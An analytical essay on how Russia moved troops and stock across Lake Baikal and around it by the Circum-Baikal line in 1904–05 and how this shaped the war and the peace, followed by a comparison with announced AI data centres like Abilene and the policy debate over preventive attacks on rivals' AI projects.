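Locomotives were harder to move because each weighed over 45 tonnes. In a trial, the front wheels of an old 30-tonne engine sank into the ice, but workers lifted the engine out and got it ashore. A cable in the New Zealand Times' *The Trans-Siberian Line* (1904) reported that a locomotive had fallen through the ice, which may refer to this accident. Khilkov then had each engine taken apart so that no part weighed more than 30 tonnes. The boiler travelled on flat wagons and the frame rolled on its own wheels. The first 20 engines reached the eastern shore on 20 March, and the last arrived on 22 March.

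Pashkov, Cloman and Pratt all give 65 locomotives. Cloman's figures for wagons and coaches add up to 2,387, and Pratt's to 2,338. *The Baikal Railway* (The Star, Christchurch, 1904) gives 2,400 wagons but 420 locomotives. The locomotive figure is probably an error in the cable, since it would be two-thirds of all the engines Cloman lists for the railway when the war began.

These engines and wagons relieved the worst shortage on the eastern lines. Khilkov had written to Kuropatkin in February that any further increase in Manchurian traffic depended almost entirely on rolling stock.

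Pashkov's count of the soldiers who crossed on foot and the 16,000 passengers he lists separately add up to only about 42,000. Cloman's figure of 115,000 is hard to believe, because even at the high estimate of 36,000 men a month, the line beyond the lake could have taken only some 70,000 by early April. Cloman may have included men who crossed by ferry later that month.

### The ferries and the Circum-Baikal line

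By the end of April, trains could run from Kultuk, at the south-western corner of Lake Baikal, to the lines farther east. For a few weeks, soldiers left their trains at Irkutsk and marched 55 miles to Kultuk. Once the ice had gone, the two ferries and some hired steamers took over. A new harbour at Tankhoi had halved the crossing, and the larger ferry made three or four trips a day instead of one or two.

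In 1904 the ferries carried 621,400 people, most of them soldiers. Pashkov calculates that the whole fleet could move ten full trains a day. The lake crossing also supplied the Manchurian lines with 532,000 rails, 240 locomotives and 3,410 wagons.

Pratt says 112 of the Circum-Baikal line's 160 miles were still unbuilt when the war broke out. In early April Khilkov said he was disappointed that the line would not be ready until August. Pratt dates its opening to 25 September and Cloman to the 26th. The line and the new harbour together cost 58.6 million roubles, more than twice the original estimate for the line alone.

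At first the line carried very little. Pashkov gives 2,800 tonnes of freight for September 1904 and 65,200 tonnes for September 1905. The comparison exaggerates the growth, because the line was open for only about 18 days of the first September by the Russian calendar, which he uses. But at the same daily rate, it would still have carried only about 4,700 tonnes in a full month, one-fourteenth of the later figure.

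The ferries therefore kept running until ice stopped them on 25 January 1905, and started again on 9 May. The table shows how freight crossed or went round the lake between February 1904 and September 1905.

| Route | Tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Circum-Baikal line | 511,500 | 60% |
| Ferries and other vessels | 287,300 | 34% |
| Horse transport over the ice | 58,400 | 7% |

The new track helped most in its first winter, when trains could still run while the ferries were out of service. Builders were still adding retaining walls and galleries in October 1905.

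### Scheduled trains and trains that arrived

Pashkov gives the dates when new timetables took effect. The table shows the 1904 dates in the Western calendar and compares the schedules with the trains that other witnesses say actually ran.

| Timetable from | Scheduled pairs of trains a day | Trains reported running |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April 1904 | 9 | After three months of war: 3 military, 1 mail and sometimes 1 ambulance train (Pratt) |
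| 28 July 1904 | 12 | No figure |
| 28 September 1904 | 16.5 | 28 October to 14 December: 9 a day reaching Harbin, of which 5.5 carried troops (Kuropatkin) |
| August 1905 | 20 | At the peace: 10 to 12 for military use (Kuropatkin). In September: 20 claimed (Cloman) |

For early 1905, Cloman reports 14 pairs of trains in operation, and Pashkov gives a capacity of 17 pairs by March. Much of the gap between these figures and Kuropatkin's arises because the men counted different trains. Only nine of Pashkov's 17 pairs were military. The others carried mail, the sick, coal, firewood, food and track workers. (His list adds up to 16.) Kuropatkin wanted to know how many trains reached his army, so he had no reason to count one delivering firewood to a Siberian station.

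In October 1904 the war minister also promised Kuropatkin that the Siberian line would run twelve pairs of military trains a day from the 28th, but it did not do so for almost a year. Materials for improving the railway took up train space that the army needed. The finance minister estimated that the Manchurian lines needed 3,000 truckloads of materials, but the railway sent only about 200 in April and 200 in May.

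Poor management wasted some of the railway's capacity. In September 1904 reservists took seven days to cover the 337 miles from Harbin to Mukden, an average of two miles an hour. On 5 December so many trains were stuck at Harbin that traffic stopped for twelve hours. Colonel Waters, a British observer whom Pratt quotes, heard that Viceroy Alekseev and a grand duke had left Port Arthur in May on three special trains, one of them for baggage, while the fortress was short of ammunition.

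Rolling stock became much less of a problem. By January 1905 the European lines had sent 855 locomotives and 26,895 freight cars, five times as many cars as the Siberian railway had owned when the war began.

In January 1904, the railway administration claimed it could move 75,000 soldiers a month with their equipment, according to Press' *Capabilities of the Siberian Railway* (1904). Kuropatkin's army took nine months to grow from about 145,000 men to 300,000, a net gain of about 17,000 a month. If Russia then reached a million men in the next ten months, the gain was about 70,000 a month. This later rate is less certain because the million includes troops far behind the front, and neither rate counts the men who replaced losses. But the railway probably couldn't move as many men as the administration claimed until about a year after the claim.

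### Reinforcements and the battles of 1904–05

Russia fought the battles of 1904 with whatever troops had arrived, and some went into action straight from the train.

| Battle | Main reinforcements by then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yalu, 1 May 1904 | Extra battalions for regiments already in the region | Russian defeat |
| Te-li-ssu, 14 June | A Siberian corps, but it did not take part | Russian defeat |
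| Liaoyang, August–September | Three more corps, not complete until 2 September | Russian retreat |
| Sha Ho, October | Two more corps | No clear winner |
| Mukden, February–March 1905 | Two more corps and five rifle brigades | Russian defeat |

Kuropatkin had between 150,000 and 180,000 men at Liaoyang and on the Sha Ho. New corps took up so many trains that he could not replace his losses. Between 14 May and 14 October 1904 his army lost over 100,000 men killed, wounded or sick, and received 21,000 replacements.

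Japan could bring its replacements by sea and cut the railway in the far south, where its troops had landed. Japanese soldiers broke the line to Port Arthur on 6 May 1904. The Russians repaired it and got one more trainload of ammunition through before the Japanese cut it for good a week later. When Port Arthur surrendered on 2 January 1905, the army that had besieged it was free to march north.

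The railway then stopped bringing troops for over a month to clear a backlog of stores. Kuropatkin thinks this deprived him of a reserve of more than sixty battalions at Mukden. In one volume he says his army was 50,000 men below full strength that February, and in the other he says it was 300,000 below when it fought at Mukden. The smaller figure fits his detailed account better.

Kuropatkin's claim that one more train a day would have won Liaoyang is open to some doubt. The extra trains would have brought him the 1st Corps and the 6th Siberian Corps. He had both by October, when he attacked on the Sha Ho, lost about 45,000 killed and wounded, and did not win. That battle shows that two more corps did not guarantee victory, though the comparison with Liaoyang is imperfect because Japan had also brought in more men by then.

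After Mukden the Russians fell back to Hsi-ping-kai, farther up the railway, and built three lines of defence. Kuropatkin says they had 600,000 rifles there by the summer, and two-thirds of the million men in the region had, by his account, not yet been under fire.

### What the railway contributed to the peace

The Japanese did not make another major attack on land. Kuropatkin quotes Japanese army medical figures of nearly 220,000 killed and wounded, and 135,000 dead from all causes. He adds that Japan called up its 1905 and 1906 recruits early, ran short of artillery ammunition and struggled to raise money. He believed that Russia made peace just as it was about to win. As a defeated general, he had obvious reasons to think so, and he judged enemy morale largely from prisoners and captured letters. The casualty figures are better evidence that Japan could not have kept up the war at the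 same rate for long.

The British official history, which Pratt quotes, gives two reasons why Japan gained less than it had hoped. Port Arthur held out longer than expected, and the railway "enabled Russia to place more men in the field than had been thought possible". The Russian army was growing every month, which helps to explain why Russia could refuse to pay an indemnity at Portsmouth even though Japan could threaten to go on fighting.

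Cloman thought the rise from 14 to 20 pairs of trains a day must have profoundly affected the negotiations. He offered no evidence from the negotiators, and the 20-pair timetable began only in August 1905, when the talks were already under way. The larger army that earlier trains had brought is more likely to have influenced the talks.

That army could not regain control of the sea. At the battle of Tsushima on 27 and 28 May 1905, Japan sank or captured 30 of the 47 ships in the fleet that Russia had sent from the Baltic. Even Kuropatkin accepts that this defeat led to the peace talks.

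### Whether Japan expected the gap to stay open

Cloman argues that Japan did not expect Russia to close the gap at Lake Baikal during the war. He says the Japanese had admitted that their calculations about the railway were wrong, but he does not name anyone who said so. He also infers that because Japanese agents had watched the Manchurian railway for years, they must have known that the Khingan tunnel was only weeks from completion. Since the tunnel would not delay Russian traffic for long, he concludes that Japan must have been counting on the lake to do so.

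This does not follow, because poor water supplies and a shortage of engines and wagons also held back the eastern lines. The new track was also not a secret. Well before the war, the press had forecast that the railway would be complete in 1904, and in April of that year newspapers on the other side of the world printed Khilkov's August date. The Japanese General Staff is unlikely to have assumed that nothing would come of it.

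Japan more probably misjudged how much the railway would carry. Pashkov also writes that Japan did not expect Russia to organise an effective supply line. Japanese planners could have known that the line around the lake would soon open but not foreseen that it would carry 16 pairs of trains a day. They would also have worried less about the date if they expected the fighting to be nearly over by then, as the plan for a short war assumed.

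### If Japan had waited, or Russia had not hurried

Whether the attack was well timed depends partly on how fast the railway would have improved in peacetime. Between 1901 and 1903, the daily military allowance on the Chinese Eastern Railway grew by about 30 wagons, or roughly one train, each year. In ten months during the war, traffic rose from three trains a day to nine, about seven times the prewar rate of growth.

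If Japan had waited until February 1905 and Russia had kept working on the railway at the old pace, Russia would have had about four military trains a day and perhaps 112 to 118 battalions in the region against Japan's 156. Japan would still have been well ahead on land. But Russia might have moved faster. In mid-January 1904, before the attack, the tsar had appointed a committee to plan for seven military trains a day, and officials later put the cost of the work on the Manchurian lines at about £4.4 million. If Russia had finished that work within a year, Japan would have had three months or less before Russia could gather 300,000 men.

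The greater danger in waiting was at sea. Once Russia's four new battleships arrived, Japan might have had a strong army but no safe way to ship it to the mainland.

If Russia had kept improving the railway only at its peacetime rate after Japan attacked, the line would have carried just four military trains a day by early 1905. That would not have been enough to feed the army Russia actually had, since food alone was taking five trains a day by November 1904 and local supplies were running out. Kuropatkin would have had to keep a much smaller army or retreat towards Harbin, and Japan could probably have demanded more at the peace conference.

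If Japan attacked to stop Russia from growing stronger on land, the attack instead sped up that growth. Kuropatkin had expected to need two or three years of peace, but within about eighteen months of the attack, the railway was running more than the seven military trains a day he had first asked for. Much of that improvement outlasted the war. Japan did far better against Russia's other sources of strength, destroying most of the fleet and taking Port Arthur and the southern branch of the railway.

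### Timing, command and revolution

The date Japan chose for its attack helps most to explain its first victories. Kuropatkin says that if Japan had attacked when six military trains a day were already running, he would have had three corps at Te-li-ssu instead of one. But the railway was only part of the trouble, because Russia was also slow to mobilise the corps in Europe.

Russian commanders also made poor use of the troops they had. Until 25 October 1904 Kuropatkin was subordinate to Alekseev, who ordered the advance that ended at Te-li-ssu although Kuropatkin thought the army was not ready. In two of the July battles, three corps withdrew after losing fewer men in total than one regiment later lost at Mukden. Kuropatkin lists a lack of determination among commanders of every rank as one of the causes of defeat, and he had no reason to invent this because he was trying to blame the railway.

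The timing of Japan's attack explains less about Russia's defeat at Mukden. By then Russia had had a year to bring up troops, and eight corps had made the journey. A better railway would still have helped, but so would better handling of the trains and of the army.

Revolution at home explains why Russia stopped fighting when its army was at its largest. Soldiers travelling east carried revolutionary leaflets that urged them to lose the war, and in June 1905 Moscow's town council discussed asking representatives of the people to consider peace. The defeats had added to this unrest, so Japan's early attack contributed to it indirectly. But Japan's leaders could not have known in February 1904 that a revolution would begin within a year, and without one Russia might have used its new army to fight on.

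## Announced AI data centres compared with the railway

Russian officials gave the press target dates for their railway years in advance, and Japanese officers could plan around them. Companies that build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) now similarly announce a site, a completion date and a capacity. They give the capacity in megawatts because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. Several writers on security have asked whether a rival government might attack such projects to stop another country from pulling ahead in AI.

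### Who expects an attack, and why

Most of these writers are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such a standoff could escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres, and says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if defenders learned to stop cyberattacks and secret sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously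 unstable.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A related reply, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

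Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to the questions that historians ask about 1904. They think a war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a RAND version of the analysis that lists four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Each has a counterpart in 1904. The railway and the new battleships were expected to strengthen Russia, and Japan planned to cripple the squadron at Port Arthur, expected to lose half its navy, and feared that Russia would not leave Korea alone.

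CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, suggests that the United States consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI through a surprise breakthrough. It formally recommends only an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of AI incidents, doesn't mention that the formal recommendation is milder, but does note that many people criticised the idea as reckless and that no attack had taken place.

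Writers in this debate usually draw comparisons with nuclear weapons. The analogy with the Trans-Siberian Railway does not come from them, and it holds only to the extent that the two cases share features.

### Abilene, as announced and as built

The best documented large site is at Abilene in Texas. It is part of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In March 2025 the builder, Crusoe (2025), announced that the first two buildings would have power in the first half of that year and that all eight would be complete in mid-2026. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses satellite pictures, permits and company statements to estimate how much was running on each date.

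| Date | Crusoe's announcement of March 2025 | Running, by Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2 buildings with power, over 200 MW | None fully running |
| 26 September 2025 | | 1 building, 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | | 2 buildings, 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | | 4 buildings, 412 MW |
| Mid-2026 | 8 buildings complete, 1,200 MW | 4 buildings, 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | | 6 buildings, 618 MW |
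| 1 November 2026 | | 8 buildings, 824 MW |

The last figure in each column describes the same eight buildings. Crusoe's 1,200 MW is the power for the whole campus, including cooling and lighting, while the 824 MW is for the computing equipment alone. Comparing the two directly would wrongly suggest that the site had fallen a third short.

The dates slipped by less than the table first suggests. "Complete" can refer to different stages of work on a data centre, as it could on the railway. Crusoe (2026) claims it brought power to the first two buildings within a year of starting work, which would be roughly on schedule, but Epoch AI thinks the second was not fully operational until December. Both can be right, because chips are installed after a building has power. The other six buildings all had walls and roofs by late July 2026, close to the announced date, although only two of them were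 in use.

Crusoe also moved its target for the site's full 1,200 MW. Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads* reports that by March 2026, when Crusoe announced a neighbouring campus, it expected to reach that capacity by the end of the year. If Epoch AI's November estimate is right, the site was about four months behind the original schedule but ahead of the revised one. Russia missed its January 1904 target for the railway by much more than four months.

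Abilene went fairly well, but that is weak evidence about the other sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reviewed the programme in April 2026 and found that none of the six other American sites had working capacity, and five were not due until the end of 2028. Plans also change after construction begins. OpenAI had meant to expand Abilene to 2,100 MW but dropped the plan, and Microsoft took over the extra 900 MW next door. A foreign government relying on the original plan would have badly overestimated OpenAI's future capacity at Abilene, but its estimate of American capacity would have been right.

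### What satellites show and what they miss

Large data centres are hard to hide because the massive chillers that keep their chips from overheating are visible from above, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says free satellite images are good enough to show when builders clear the land and put up the buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images, alongside other methods, to check permits and company statements independently. A researcher with a modest budget can therefore follow construction more closely than Kawakami could when he toured the Ussuri railway in 1897.

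Yet outsiders can misjudge whether the equipment works. On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were running at Abilene, because all four looked finished from above. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 MW was operational, equivalent to only two buildings. Epoch AI now says the other two started running in late May, so its first estimate was about five weeks early and double the true figure. Japanese officers had the same difficulty judging whether the railway's engines worked. A government with spies inside the companies would make better estimates than Epoch AI.

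Satellites reveal nothing about the software in a data centre. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy institute IAPS, says China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI improved over months or years. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could surprise it, though the fairly steady progress so far makes that less likely. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor observable. A rival can therefore estimate when a data centre will open much better than when it will make its owner dangerous.

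Analysts disagree about how this uncertainty would affect leaders. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that it could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and date are unclear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI would be the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

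### From megawatts to military power

Ōyama could calculate how many battalions a given number of trains could carry, but no comparable calculation exists for a data centre. Epoch AI estimates the finished Abilene site's capacity at about a million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip), or roughly a twentieth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nobody knows how much that would add to American strength in a dispute with China.

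One reason for caution, according to CNAS, is that a state that built AGI would gain no wealth or influence until it could use it for particular tasks more cheaply than other means. Similarly, according to the RAND analysis that Clark quotes, if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, rivals have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

A country also needs more than buildings to develop AI. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) lists chip factories, advanced lithography machines (which print circuits on chips), electricity, capital and elite engineers, of whom there are only hundreds. The railway had bottlenecks too, but they lay along one line, so a planner could find the slowest section. With AI, a shortage of chips or a better algorithm in another country could make a finished campus much less valuable than people would expect from its megawatts.

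A government might act on the belief anyway. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the same volume as Kreps, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whether or not they are right. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". The paper means a window for building, not fighting, but an official in Beijing could read this as a forecast of Chinese decline.

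RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants received intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They concentrated on learning more about advanced AI at home and abroad, and on building the government's capacity to understand it. Japan's leaders also spent years gathering information before they attacked Russia. The exercise is a poor guide to how officials would act in a real crisis, because participants faced no real losses.

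### Two builders and many owners

Only Russia had the railway in 1904, whereas the United States and China are both building data centres today. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or 2 per cent of US output. China began a programme in 2022 to place data centres in its western provinces, where power is plentiful, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America’s hidden arms race with China* (2026). A state that expects to catch up has a reason to wait, much as Russia did in 1903. The danger is greater if one government decides that it is falling behind permanently. CNAS doubts that China sees the matter this way yet, because AGI is the guiding aim in Silicon Valley but not among Chinese AI developers.

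Growth in steps gives a rival more chances to bargain than one sudden jump would, and Abilene grew two buildings at a time. However, *Largest AI Data Center* reports Epoch AI's finding that the computing capacity of the largest data centre doubles every seven months, and at that rate the steps are large.

Private ownership of data centres makes it harder to strike a bargain. The tsar could have ordered his officials to run fewer trains or withdraw from Mukden. An American president who promised restraint would have to bind several competing companies, whose plans change for commercial reasons. Foreign governments might also struggle to tell a company's ambition from national policy, as Japan did with the Russian timber company on the Yalu.

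A free hand in Korea might have offset Russia's growth for Japan, but it is hard to think of a concession that would do the same in a dispute over AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume with Kreps, consider traditional arms control unsuitable because military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that would make military systems recognisable. A limit on the size of data centres would be easier to verify from above, but it would not cover better algorithms. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

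### The cost of attacking a nuclear power

Neither Japan nor Russia could destroy the other. In the bargaining model of 1904, if the damage Japan suffers from war rises from 0.1 to 0.5 of the yearly prize, a fight at even odds is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to Japan. Japan should then accept any peace that leaves it something, however fast its power is declining. Nuclear weapons raise the damage to at least that level.

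James Fearon, whose theory the model follows, argues in the volume with Kreps that AGI would not change this. He doubts that it could make a disarming first strike reliable or a defence against nuclear attack perfect. Nobody could test either properly, and the other side could use decoys or other means of delivery. IAPS adds that a state can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. If they are right, a country that fell behind in AI would still be safe from invasion, whereas Japanese leaders could not say the same of Korea.

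If leaders believe that a stronger rival will destroy them, peace is worth less than nothing too, and a gamble may look better than waiting. In RAND's analysis, as Clark quotes it, even such leaders would also have to believe that they could use force without starting a general war that would "guarantee the same fate". It would be hard to believe both things about a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons probably deter open strikes much better than secret sabotage because, as Mueller points out, threats of retaliation work poorly when the victim cannot prove who was responsible.

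### Whether an attack would delay the project

Japan's attack made Russia improve the railway several times faster than before. An attack on data centres could have the same effect if it persuaded the victim's government to pay for new sites and remove obstacles to building them. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest campuses to become high-value targets in war. However, the Abilene campus accounts for only about an eighth of Stargate's planned capacity, and Stargate is one of several programmes. Abilene's first building took 16 months from bare ground to full operation. In the analysis that Clark quotes, RAND advises spreading computing across hardened sites with spare capacity, so that no single loss is critical.

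The need to replace chips could make recovery slower than the railway comparison suggests. Russia borrowed engines and wagons from its European lines, but a company that lost tens of thousands of advanced chips would have to wait for new ones from factories that also supply other buyers. The delay would depend on whether the government could move chips from elsewhere.

Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. Because the war was already under way, the attacks are evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but not that anyone has fought to stop a rival's AI.

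Japan also gained Port Arthur and part of the railway in the war. A state that destroyed a data centre from a distance would capture nothing, and its rival could start rebuilding with a much stronger motive to finish.
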